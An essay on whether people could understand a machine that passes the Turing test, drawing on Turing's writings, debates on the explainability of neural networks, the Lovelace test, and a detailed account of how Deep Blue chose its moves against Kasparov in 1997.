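# Could humans understand a machine that passes the Turing test, and does AI need to be understandable?

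## What does it mean to understand a machine that passes the Turing test?

In the Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The machine passes if judges cannot do so reliably. Most of the argument about the test since then has been over whether passing would prove that the machine thinks or has a mind. People also disagree about whether anyone who had to live with such a machine could explain how it works, or why it gave the answers it gave.

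Some people think that humans could not explain a machine that passes the Turing test, that they already cannot explain IBM's chess computer Deep Blue or its quiz-playing system Watson, and that this need not matter. Others think that the people who build an AI system, use it or are judged by it must be able to understand it. The two sides often mean different things by "understand", so it helps to settle what the test involves and what an explanation of the machine would have to contain.

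### The rules of the test

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Their answers are typed, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most people now have in mind, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person, knowing that one of them is a machine. The questions can be about anything, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a long addition.

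Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That is a fairly modest standard, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the figure as a prediction about the year 2000 and not as the pass mark, and notes that the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. Saying that a machine passed the Turing test therefore means little without specifying which version. In 2014, people claimed that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a very small trial. Language models now pass some more serious versions.

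Whatever the settings, the judge sees only the text. In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) follow the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in arguing that the test measures the judge's response rather than the machine's ability at any particular task. Their examples come from the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversation programs. One winning program was designed to make typing mistakes and backspace to correct them at human speed. In another case, judges mistook a human for a machine because the human wrote long, polished, informative paragraphs.

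In Turing's sample dialogue, a judge asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column would produce exactly this answer, and so would a program designed to make human-like mistakes. A judge who sees only the text cannot tell which happened.

Passing therefore implies nothing about whether the inside is hard to explain. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, since nicknamed Blockhead, that runs on an enormous look-up table with a prepared response for every possible input at every stage. A table of this kind built for conversation would pass, and one sentence would describe its procedure: find the conversation so far, then type the reply stored beside it. Nobody could build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by Drew McDermott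 that a table for just fifty exchanges would need about 10 to the power of 22,278 entries. Blockhead is thus no reason to expect that a machine anyone could really build would be simple inside. But it does block the inference from "it talks like a person" to "nobody could explain it", and anyone who wants that conclusion has to get it from facts about how the machine works. (Turing himself allowed for machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they operated, but he did not derive this from the test.)

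The philosopher John Searle asked whether a program that handles language perfectly would understand anything. Whether we can understand the program is a separate question, and answering one does not settle the other. People understand thermostats completely without supposing that thermostats understand them, and they believe other people understand them while knowing very little about how brains produce speech.

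### Procedure, reason and prediction

The dispute depends on the difference between two kinds of explanation, both of which can be given for a pocket calculator. An account of the procedure explains how a system works in general: its parts, its algorithm and, if it learned from data, how its makers trained it. A calculator might have a store that holds the digits of the two numbers, a small circuit that adds one pair of digits plus any carry, and a control unit that applies the circuit to each column from right to left. These are the three parts that Turing gave for digital computers in general: store, executive unit and control. This account applies to every addition the calculator does, without describing any particular one.

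A reason for an output explains why the system gave this answer and not another, and it has to be short enough for a person to follow and check. For example, the display shows a 7 in the hundreds place of 105721 because 9 and 7 make 16, and the carry of one from the tens column makes 17.

Lawyers needed the same distinction to work out what a company owes someone when a computer has made a decision about them. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) separates explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions", and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a credit-scoring system has scored anyone, the provider can describe only its general logic, such as the kinds of data it considers, the purpose of the score and how lenders use it. Afterwards, the provider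 can also tell an applicant which facts about her counted and how heavily. If the model is simple and fully disclosed, an outsider could use the general description to work out the explanation of a specific decision in advance, as with the calculator. With complex statistical methods, the provider may be unable to explain a specific decision even afterwards.

A person can understand the procedure an artificial neural network follows without being able to explain why it produced a particular output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in ordinary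 courses. After training, researchers can also read every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody can say how such a network chooses one Go move over another, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. How far later research has changed this is an empirical question, but understanding the procedure would still be different from being able to explain an output.

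Predicting what a machine will do is different from understanding how it works. A shopkeeper who has never seen a circuit diagram knows what a calculator will show for 12 times 12. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for knowing what a thing is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. People can trust a machine while knowing even less about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a model that people know only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, which they can believe only on external grounds, such as a good record. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in software engineering, where a model may accurately predict which changes to a program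 are risky without showing engineers why.

Being able to predict a machine step by step also does not explain it. Turing noted that a digital computer moves between distinct states, so anyone with the full table of its states could in principle calculate everything it will do. He estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 states. No person could read a table that large, let alone find in it a reason for the machine's behavior that they could check.

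### An explanation for whom?

Even for a calculator, different people need different explanations. The engineer who designs it wants an explanation of the circuit. The user wants to know, among other things, whether it multiplies before it adds. For 3 + 4 × 2, a cheap model will usually show 14, while a scientific one shows 11. A customer who disputes a bill only wants to see the calculation.

Here, a system is opaque to a person when that person cannot get the explanation they need, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take this point from the sociologist Jenna Burrell and extend it. Some users lack the training to follow an explanation. An expert may also be unable to get the explanation they need, because a model has too many connections for anyone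 to go through, or because its makers retrain it every few weeks and replace it before a review is finished.

The person a system judges is usually the worst placed to understand it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the ratings firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know what had counted against her, rather than to see source code. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied.

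The most usable definition for all these people comes from the computer scientists Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. They want it to be clear which factors caused a system's action, and they call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to one input feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Their example is a program that judges whether a passage of text is favourable or hostile by adding up a weight for each word. It may hold thousands of weights, but anyone can look up one word and see how the total would change without it.

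This criterion is weaker than the one other researchers had proposed, which was the ability to work out the whole output by hand. Anyone who can do that can also foresee the effect of a change, but someone may foresee the effect of a change without being able to work out the whole output. A machine's good track record is not enough to meet the criterion, since people who trust an oracle because of its record cannot say what would have changed its answer.

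Drawing on research in psychology, Weld and Bansal add that people who ask "why?" nearly always mean "why this rather than that?", and often leave the "that" unspoken. Suppose a program labels a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. "Because it is blue" is a good answer for someone who expected a chickadee. But someone who wondered why the program did not say "denim pants" needs to hear about the wings and the beak, since denim is usually blue too.

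I think the definition is harder to apply to a system that holds conversations, because it best suits examples with named features and few possible outputs. In a Turing test, the input is the whole conversation so far, and the reply could have been any of countless others. We can still sensibly ask what would have changed the answer, but we have no short list of factors to start from.

### Interpretation without complete explanation

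The philosopher Rémy Demichelis argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; his English translation 2026) that neural networks can be interpreted but never completely explained. He reserves "explainability" for the kind of account mathematics offers, with no ambiguity left. He uses "interpretability" for the partial estimates that researchers can actually obtain, whether of a single decision, such as why an applicant was refused a loan, or of the model as a whole, such as what generally matters for getting one.

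Demichelis first contrasts neural networks with older AI programs, which manipulated symbols that meant something to their programmers, such as "red" or "dog". A neural network turns its input into numbers and mixes them repeatedly, until nobody can say what the value 0.42 at neuron 456 stands for. He adds that any explanation a person can use must leave things out. He compares an explanation as detailed as the network to the map in a Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts and which later generations find useless.

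Demichelis's more original argument concerns language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears, and who cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. A network that learns from labelled pictures faces a similar problem. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, the network may attach the label "wolf" to the snow. Demichelis also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words get their meaning from use in particular situations, and that no set of rules can fix that use because each rule would need another rule for applying it. Engineers turned to neural networks because they could not write down rules for telling cats from dogs. Demichelis concludes that asking for the rule afterwards means asking for something that never existed.

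This argument is persuasive against the hope of total transparency, but it sets a very high standard. The explanation of the calculator's 7 leaves out the voltages and the transistors, and nobody thinks it worse for that. The wolf example is even evidence against the more pessimistic reading, since "it was going by the snow" is a reason for an output. That reason is incomplete, but it is short, checkable and useful to anyone who wants to repair the system. Demichelis accepts this when he calls interpretation makeshift but not useless, and he insists that developers owe the effort of interpretation to people whom biased systems harm.

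His inference from language to mechanism is weaker. People may follow no rule that anyone can state when they use the word "cat", but a trained network still performs a definite calculation, and we can ask which parts of it affected the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view and treat the network's internal mechanism as an implicit explanation that researchers can try to extract. They consider an extracted explanation faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's own. They concede that the project depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in such a network, and they offer no argument for it.

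### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that nobody would understand a machine that passes the Turing test may be making any of three claims:

- Humans could not understand it, whatever time, tools and help they had.
- Humans would not understand it in practice, because it is too big, changes too fast or costs too much to study.
- Humans need not understand it, because they can test it, supervise it or use it well without an explanation.

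The claims need different support. A proof about the limits of the human mind would bear on "could not", while a survey of what laboratories can currently explain bears on "would not". "Need not" is partly a question of values, and it depends on what the machine is for and whom its mistakes would harm. If humans could not understand the machine, they would not, but they might also fail to understand a machine that they could understand. Neither claim shows that understanding is unnecessary, since a machine might be too dangerous to use precisely because it is impossible to understand.

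Wood and Rebera touch on all three. They distinguish opacity "in principle" from opacity "in practice", find both in virtually every system that learns from large datasets, and still argue that soldiers and others can use such systems responsibly. But their "in principle" includes cases where the relevant mathematics is merely not yet known, which is a much weaker claim than that humans could not understand the system. Their defence of use without understanding also requires users to have, besides good character and practised judgment, a minimum of knowledge about how the system functions, which is part of an account of the procedure.

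## Did Turing expect the makers of such a machine to understand it?

Turing expected the makers of a machine that could pass his test to know how they had built and taught it, but to know little about what went on inside it while it talked. His remarks on this are scattered across a 1948 report, the 1950 paper and a 1952 radio discussion, and he made some of them while answering different questions.

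### Machines their makers cannot describe

Turing had to decide what would count as a machine before he could ask whether one might do well in the imitation game. He wanted to allow engineers to use any technique, and to exclude human beings born in the usual way. He also wanted to include machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method.

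Turing found it hard to satisfy all three wishes at once. If any technique is allowed, engineers might one day grow a complete person from a single cell of a man's skin. That would be a great feat of biology, but he thought nobody would want to call it constructing a thinking machine. So he dropped the wish to allow any technique and admitted only digital computers.

This restriction also seems to exclude machines that their makers cannot describe. A digital computer follows a table of instructions. Turing explains that to make it imitate a person doing a complex task, the programmer asks the person how they do it and translates the answer into instructions. A programmer who works this way understands the method before the machine runs.

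But Turing restricted only the kind of machine, not how its instructions were produced. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. If engineers found an intelligent machine of this kind by trial and error and could not explain it, a digital computer could still imitate it, provided someone had the full table of its states. The computer's designers would understand their hardware perfectly but know no better than anyone else why the behaviour was intelligent.

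### The child machine

Turing returned to the experimental method at the end of the paper, where he asked how anyone could write the program. He guessed that playing the game well would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish if they threw nothing away, so he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

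His alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind, then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the first program could be short. Experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it. He was therefore relying on people to understand at least some of the machine's failures.

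Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. The designers would build the machine so that a punishment made it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward made it more likely to. This would be very slow on its own, because each signal carries so little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing would be punished for a great many wrong guesses. The teacher would therefore also need another way to communicate, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

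Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference built in. In the second case, definitions and propositions would fill most of the store, each marked as an established fact, a conjecture, a statement by an authority and so on. A person could presumably read much of what such a machine had learned, although Turing doesn't say so. He managed to teach one simple child machine a few things himself, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

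He then wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He expected this to apply most strongly to the later education of a machine whose original design had been well tested. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, and succeeds only with a struggle.

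Turing also considered how a machine could learn at all. Its rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how they could change. He answered that the basic rules stay the same and learning changes only rules that hold for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The makers of a child machine would know its basic rules because they wrote them, so they could describe the procedure. They might still be unable to give the reason for an output, because it would depend on what the machine had learned after they built it.

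Turing's claim about the teacher is fairly modest, since he doesn't argue that someone who stopped teaching and studied the machine would fail to find out what it had learned. In a talk from about 1951, quoted in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020), he proposed that a highly competent schoolmaster educate the machine but be forbidden any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. He would not have needed to forbid this knowledge if it were impossible to get.

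### A program that nobody could guess

Turing described a machine that an observer could not work out, but he used it in an argument about people. Some of his opponents held that no set of rules could cover everything a person should do, and that people therefore cannot be machines. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover everything, since a driver who sees the red and green lights come on together has to improvise. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People might have no complete rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour that nobody has discovered.

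To show how hard such laws can be to find, Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried, and doubted that even a thousand years would be enough.

The arithmetic supports him. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would collect about sixteen billion replies in a thousand years, which is fewer than two for every million possible inputs, so predicting the rest would require working out the rule. If Turing's units were binary digits, there are 2^1000 possible programs of that length, a number with 302 digits. In principle, a few dozen replies would probably rule out almost all the wrong programs, because each reply is so specific, but nobody could search through that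 many programs to find the right one.

A judge who sees only a machine's answers may thus be unable to explain even a tiny program, however long the questioning lasts. But Turing had the program, so he could have traced its steps for any input and explained exactly why the machine gave that reply. Anyone else who read the instructions and knew the machine's code could have done the same.

Turing made a similar point in a 1951 broadcast, which Proudfoot discusses in a chapter on Turing's view of free will. He said it is not difficult to design a machine whose behaviour looks quite random to anyone who doesn't know the details of its construction. His 1948 report gives the example of a machine that uses the digits of π to make its choices where another machine would throw dice. Someone who knows this can predict every choice.

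The makers of a machine that passes the Turing test can look inside it, so the Manchester program is poor evidence that they would fail to understand it. The child machine is a better reason for doubt, because nobody wrote down most of what it has learned. Its makers might read everything in its memory without finding an explanation they could follow.

### Explaining intelligence away

Turing also thought that being able to explain a machine affects whether people see it as intelligent. His 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the main passage in full. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its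 behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

He followed this with an experiment, which was the first version of the imitation game. It needs three people, A, B and C, and a "paper machine", a set of rules for playing chess that a person carries out with pencil and paper. A and C are rather poor players. B works the paper machine, and should ideally be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he can work it fairly fast. C sits in another room and plays against either A or the paper machine, and may find it quite hard to tell which. Turing said this was a rather idealised form of an experiment he had actually done.

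In the experiment, B can give the reason for every move because he works each one out from the rules, but C sees only the moves. If Turing was right about the psychology, C may feel that he is up against an intelligent opponent while B, who produces the moves, has no such feeling. Turing wrote elsewhere in his report, as Proudfoot notes, that playing against a paper machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

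C's ignorance alone would not produce this feeling, since people also tend not to see intelligence in behaviour that seems to have no plan. In the 1950 paper, Turing similarly described intelligent behaviour as departing slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, but not so far that it becomes random.

He returned to the subject in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop calling what it does thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". He suggested that one might therefore be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. Making a thinking machine would then mean making one that did interesting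 things without our quite knowing how.

Jefferson asked whether Turing meant that nobody knew the wiring of the brain. Turing said no, because people knew the wiring of the computer and it still sometimes did things they had not expected. They could in principle have predicted this behaviour, but doing so was usually too much trouble. Turing's claim was therefore about what people would understand in practice, not what they could understand.

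The tendency to stop calling a process intelligent once someone has explained it is now known as the AI effect. Philosophers disagree about what Turing thought it implied for intelligence. The usual reading of his test is behaviourist, meaning that a machine is intelligent if it behaves as if it is. The philosopher James Moor proposed instead that passing the test would be good evidence, though not proof, that the machine's internal information processing amounts to thinking.

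Proudfoot rejects both readings. She argues that for Turing, intelligence depends partly on the observer's response, as some philosophers believe colour and beauty do. On this kind of theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, she takes Turing to mean that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows questions on almost anything. An average interrogator is not an expert on machines. The words "in the actual world" exclude Blockhead, because nobody could build that look-up table. The condition is only sufficient, so a machine might fail the test and still be intelligent.

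Proudfoot objects to the behaviourist reading mainly because the game measures whether the interrogator is fooled, whereas a behaviourist could simply set the machine tasks, with no deception or human contestant. Against Moor, she cites the radio discussion, in which Turing agreed with Newman that the rules forbid anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman thinks that Turing was making a technological prediction and never meant to propose a test. Proudfoot replies that Turing repeatedly called the game a test, and also a "criterion".

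Proudfoot is clearly right that Turing thought our judgements of intelligence depend partly on us, but it is less clear that he thought intelligence itself does. He wrote about what we "regard" as intelligent, and he spoke of temptation, a word people usually use when they think giving in would be a mistake. The philosopher Peter Millican takes the 1948 passage as advice to guard against prejudice. But the machine does well in the imitation game precisely when the interrogator takes it for a person, which would be an odd design if Turing thought such responses were merely errors.

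On Proudfoot's reading, a machine can be explained and still be intelligent, so the meaning of "intelligent" doesn't rule out understanding an intelligent machine. When an engineer works out what is happening inside the machine, an average interrogator in another room still sees the same answers. A physicist can likewise explain why a tomato looks red without making it any less red. The test result would change only if the explanation reached the interrogators and helped them pick out the machine. Even then, failing would not show that the machine was unintelligent, because passing is only a sufficient condition for intelligence.

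The consequence does follow if we define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand, but that definition has absurd results. A machine could stop thinking, without any change inside it, because someone had explained how it works. The paper machine would think for C but not for B. People would also stop thinking if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

Turing did not need the definition, and an image in his 1950 paper counts against it. He compares the mind to an onion. We find an operation of the mind that we can explain in purely mechanical terms, decide that it isn't the real mind, and strip it off like a skin, then find another skin underneath. If the last skin has nothing in it, he writes, the whole mind is mechanical. He does not conclude that there would be no mind, but he admits that the image is not a convincing argument.

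### The Lovelace test

Half a century later, three researchers proposed a test that a machine can pass only if its designers cannot explain what it did. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing had replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted this was largely because he did his calculations hurriedly and carelessly. According to Proudfoot, he added in 1951 that if a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it.

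In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci complain that the Turing test encourages people to build programs that fool judges with tricks, even though the builders know there is no mind behind them. They propose a stricter standard, the Lovelace test. To pass it, a machine must produce some output, such as a story, and its designers must be unable to explain how it did so. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own story-writing program, Brutus, fails because they know how it puts the stories together. Turing's Manchester program would fail for the same reason, although it would baffle everyone else. Ferrucci went on to lead the team that built Watson, and later demanded explanations from AI systems.

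An obvious objection is that this test measures the designers' ignorance. A careless programmer would be more likely than a careful one to build a machine that counts as creative, and Turing's computer would have counted as having a mind whenever he miscalculated. Bringsjord and colleagues included safeguards against this. The output must not be a fluke caused by a hardware error, and the machine must be able to repeat the process that produced it. One forgetful designer's failure to explain the output is also not enough. No one with the designer's knowledge and resources can be able to explain it, even by appealing to the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

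These conditions deal with accidents and laziness, but the result still depends on what the designers know at the time. If researchers found a better way to study the machine, it could go from passing to failing without changing.

The result also depends on what counts as an explanation. If describing the learning program and the lessons is enough, the makers of a child machine could explain any of its outputs, and it would never pass. If they have to give the reason for the particular output, the machine might pass quite easily, but so might a neural network that only tells cats from dogs, which nobody would call creative.

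## Do Deep Blue and Watson already resist explanation?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Neither could have passed the Turing test, but people sometimes cite them as proof that we already build machines we can't explain. If those people are right, a machine that could talk about anything would presumably be even harder to explain.

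In an online exchange about progress in AI, a sceptic argued that Watson resists explanation but Deep Blue doesn't. He thought neither machine had taught anyone how intelligence works. Deep Blue, he said, more or less worked through the possible continuations by brute force, using rules for judging positions that its programmers had written. He concluded that we understand chess programs and know they aren't intelligent. Watson might be intelligent, he said, but we can't tell, because the output of a machine-learning algorithm is basically a black box. Another participant objected that he was faulting chess programs because we know exactly how they work, and Watson because we don't.

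If the sceptic's position is a verdict on the machines, it does look impossible to satisfy, because a machine would get no credit until somebody explained it and would then lose its claim to credit. But he answered that the goal was to understand intelligence, so he wanted programs that are both intelligent and understood, which is a consistent aim. Whether he described Deep Blue and Watson correctly depends on how they worked, and on whether "understand" means knowing the procedure or knowing the reason for an output.

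The other participant also asked the sceptic whether he would call a regression a black box. A regression predicts a result from a weighted sum of several measurements, using the weights that fit the data best. The sceptic said yes, in the sense that we don't understand why the weights make sense. He compared it to the astronomy that Copernicus replaced, which predicted the planets equally well but explained less of what was happening. The question was a good one because the last step in Watson's procedure was a regression.

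### How Deep Blue chose a move

Like other chess programs, Deep Blue looked ahead. Such a program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, which produces a branching tree. It can't follow most branches to the end of the game, so it stops partway and uses an evaluation function to score the position it has reached on each branch, higher if the position favours the program. Then it works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

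Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions scored +3 and −1, and the replies to B lead to positions scored +1 and +0.5. The opponent would choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5. The program therefore plays B, even though A could lead to +3.

The reason for playing B is therefore a small tree with four final positions, or leaves, and it includes the refutation of A. Once a program has calculated that B guarantees +0.5 and that one reply to A leads to −1, it needs only those three leaves. It can reject A without examining the other reply, because the opponent would never allow the +3. Deep Blue used this shortcut, called alpha-beta search.

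*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, describes the version that played in 1997. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom-built chess chips. One processor searched the top of the game tree and handed positions to the others, which searched a little further and passed the resulting positions to the chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. During the match, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute.

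"Brute force" describes only part of this search. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every sequence to a depth of about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, but it followed some sequences much further. The team saw the need for this when an earlier machine, Deep Thought, lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead. So they made the program give a sequence "credit" when, for example, a player had only one good move, and extend the sequence once it had enough credit. They estimated that in some positions the longest sequences ran to about forty moves.

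The evaluation function essentially added up the points assigned to each of about 8,000 patterns that a chip could recognise. To score the rooks, for example, the chip went through the board one file (a column of eight squares) at a time. It checked whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, which of four degrees of obstruction applied, whether one of its own pawns stood there, how many of its rooks were not behind its own pawns, and how close the file was to the centre. These possibilities combine into 192 cases for each colour, and the chip looked up the value of the case it found in a table, which a person could also do by hand.

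Campbell and colleagues set most of the values themselves, with help from grandmasters who played against the machine to find its weaknesses. The team used automatic tools in only two places. One tool looked for patterns whose exact weights made little difference, so that the team could re-examine them. The other used machine learning to work out what a king's shelter of pawns should be worth, and showed that the team's own values were too low. In an interview for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalled that machine learning for games was too primitive at the time to help much. The sceptic was therefore nearly right that the programmers had written Deep Blue's judgement of positions themselves.

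Some of Deep Blue's moves needed hardly any search. In the opening, it could follow a book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had prepared. Outside the book, it gave a bonus to moves that had been popular or successful in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. If one move's bonus was far larger than the others, Deep Blue could play that move at once. Such a move can be explained briefly by saying that strong players usually play it in that position.

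A patient reader can therefore follow an account of Deep Blue's procedure. But the machine's designers acknowledged that small differences in timing changed which processor did which job, so the same position could produce different searches, and this made bugs much harder to find.

### The reason for a single move

At its average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. A person checking one per second, without sleeping, would need about 720 years. Skipping the unnecessary positions doesn't help enough. A player in the middle of a game typically has about 35 legal moves, and with that many at every turn, even the smallest proof that a move is best, searching twelve moves deep, ends in about 3.7 billion positions. This is why Weld and Bansal class deep look-ahead search as inscrutable, although each step is simple.

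Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the programmers had to give up this ability to build a machine that played better than they did. If they had entered what they thought was a good move for every position, they would never have finished, and the machine would have been no stronger than they were. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

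For some purposes, knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win may matter more than knowing the moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the builders of a more general AI would be in a similar position, since they might verify from its design what sort of solution it was searching for, but not predict which one it would find. But "it helps Deep Blue to win" is useless as an explanation of a particular move, because it applies equally to every other move Deep Blue played.

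A commentator explaining a chess move usually gives the line of play that should follow and shows what is wrong with the obvious alternative. Chess players don't expect the whole tree of possible moves. Deep Blue's logs contained a similar partial account. The machine searched in passes, each deeper than the last, and after each pass the log recorded the best move found so far, its score and the predicted line of play. The log omitted nearly all of the search, but unlike a commentator's account, it came directly from the calculation that produced the move. Anyone who doubted it while the machine was running could have set up a different reply and had Deep Blue search from there.

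### The bishop move that Kasparov did not believe

Kasparov won the first game of his six-game match against Deep Blue in 1997, then lost the second. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) wrote in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that few people would guess that White was the computer if this second game were used for a Turing test.

On move 37, Deep Blue could have played its queen to b6. Kasparov believed that this would win a pawn and that any computer would do it. Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4 instead. Kasparov resigned eight moves later, but chess players on the internet soon worked out that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. Schaeffer and Plaat accept this analysis. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him.

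After the third game, Kasparov suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He said he knew how computers played, and he couldn't see how one could miss an easy draw after finding the bishop move, which he thought only the world's best players could find. His aide Mig Greengard gave a similar account to the radio producer Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Greengard said Kasparov had set a trap that computers always fell into, but Deep Blue didn't, and he asked how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game".

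Deep Blue's search procedure explains why it found the bishop move but missed the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat write that the consequences of the bishop move lay within the depth that Deep Blue searched, while the drawing line ran a few moves beyond it. The difficulty of each for Deep Blue therefore depended on how many moves ahead it had to search. To Kasparov, the bishop move looked hard and the draw looked easy, although, as Schaeffer and Plaat remind him, he had missed the draw too.

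We can also tell from the log why Deep Blue played the bishop move rather than the queen move. Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who writes chess programs, posted the relevant part in a forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* After its tenth pass, Deep Blue preferred the queen move, with a score of 55. On the eleventh pass, the queen move's score fell to 32, and the bishop move replaced it with a score of 37. Time ran out during the twelfth pass. If Deep Blue had stopped after the tenth pass, it would have moved the queen.

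Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on this move. The last time in the log is 199, which is a little over three minutes if the unit is seconds. They also say the machine had 512 chess chips, while its designers say 480, so I would trust the log more on the timing, even in Hyatt's copy. Deep Blue could have been given extra time here under a rule its designers describe. If the score of the best move fell by 15 points or more from one pass to the next, the machine could search past its normal limit, and the queen move's score had just fallen by 23.

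The log doesn't record what the eleventh pass found wrong with the queen move. Schaeffer and Plaat believe the move won material but gave Kasparov a good deal in return. Hyatt insists it didn't win a pawn. He gave the position to another chess program, Crafty, which also ranked the queen move first initially. On a deeper pass, the move's score fell sharply, and Crafty switched to the bishop move. In the line Crafty then gave for the queen move, Black exchanges all the rooks and then the queens, and White keeps only about half of the advantage Crafty had previously calculated.

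A good chess player could follow and check this reason. But it comes from Crafty, and Deep Blue may have rejected the queen move because of a different line. An explanation can be correct about chess without being the machine's actual reason for a move. Hyatt found that the two moves were close and that a program may switch between them, so the choice depends mostly on when the search stops.

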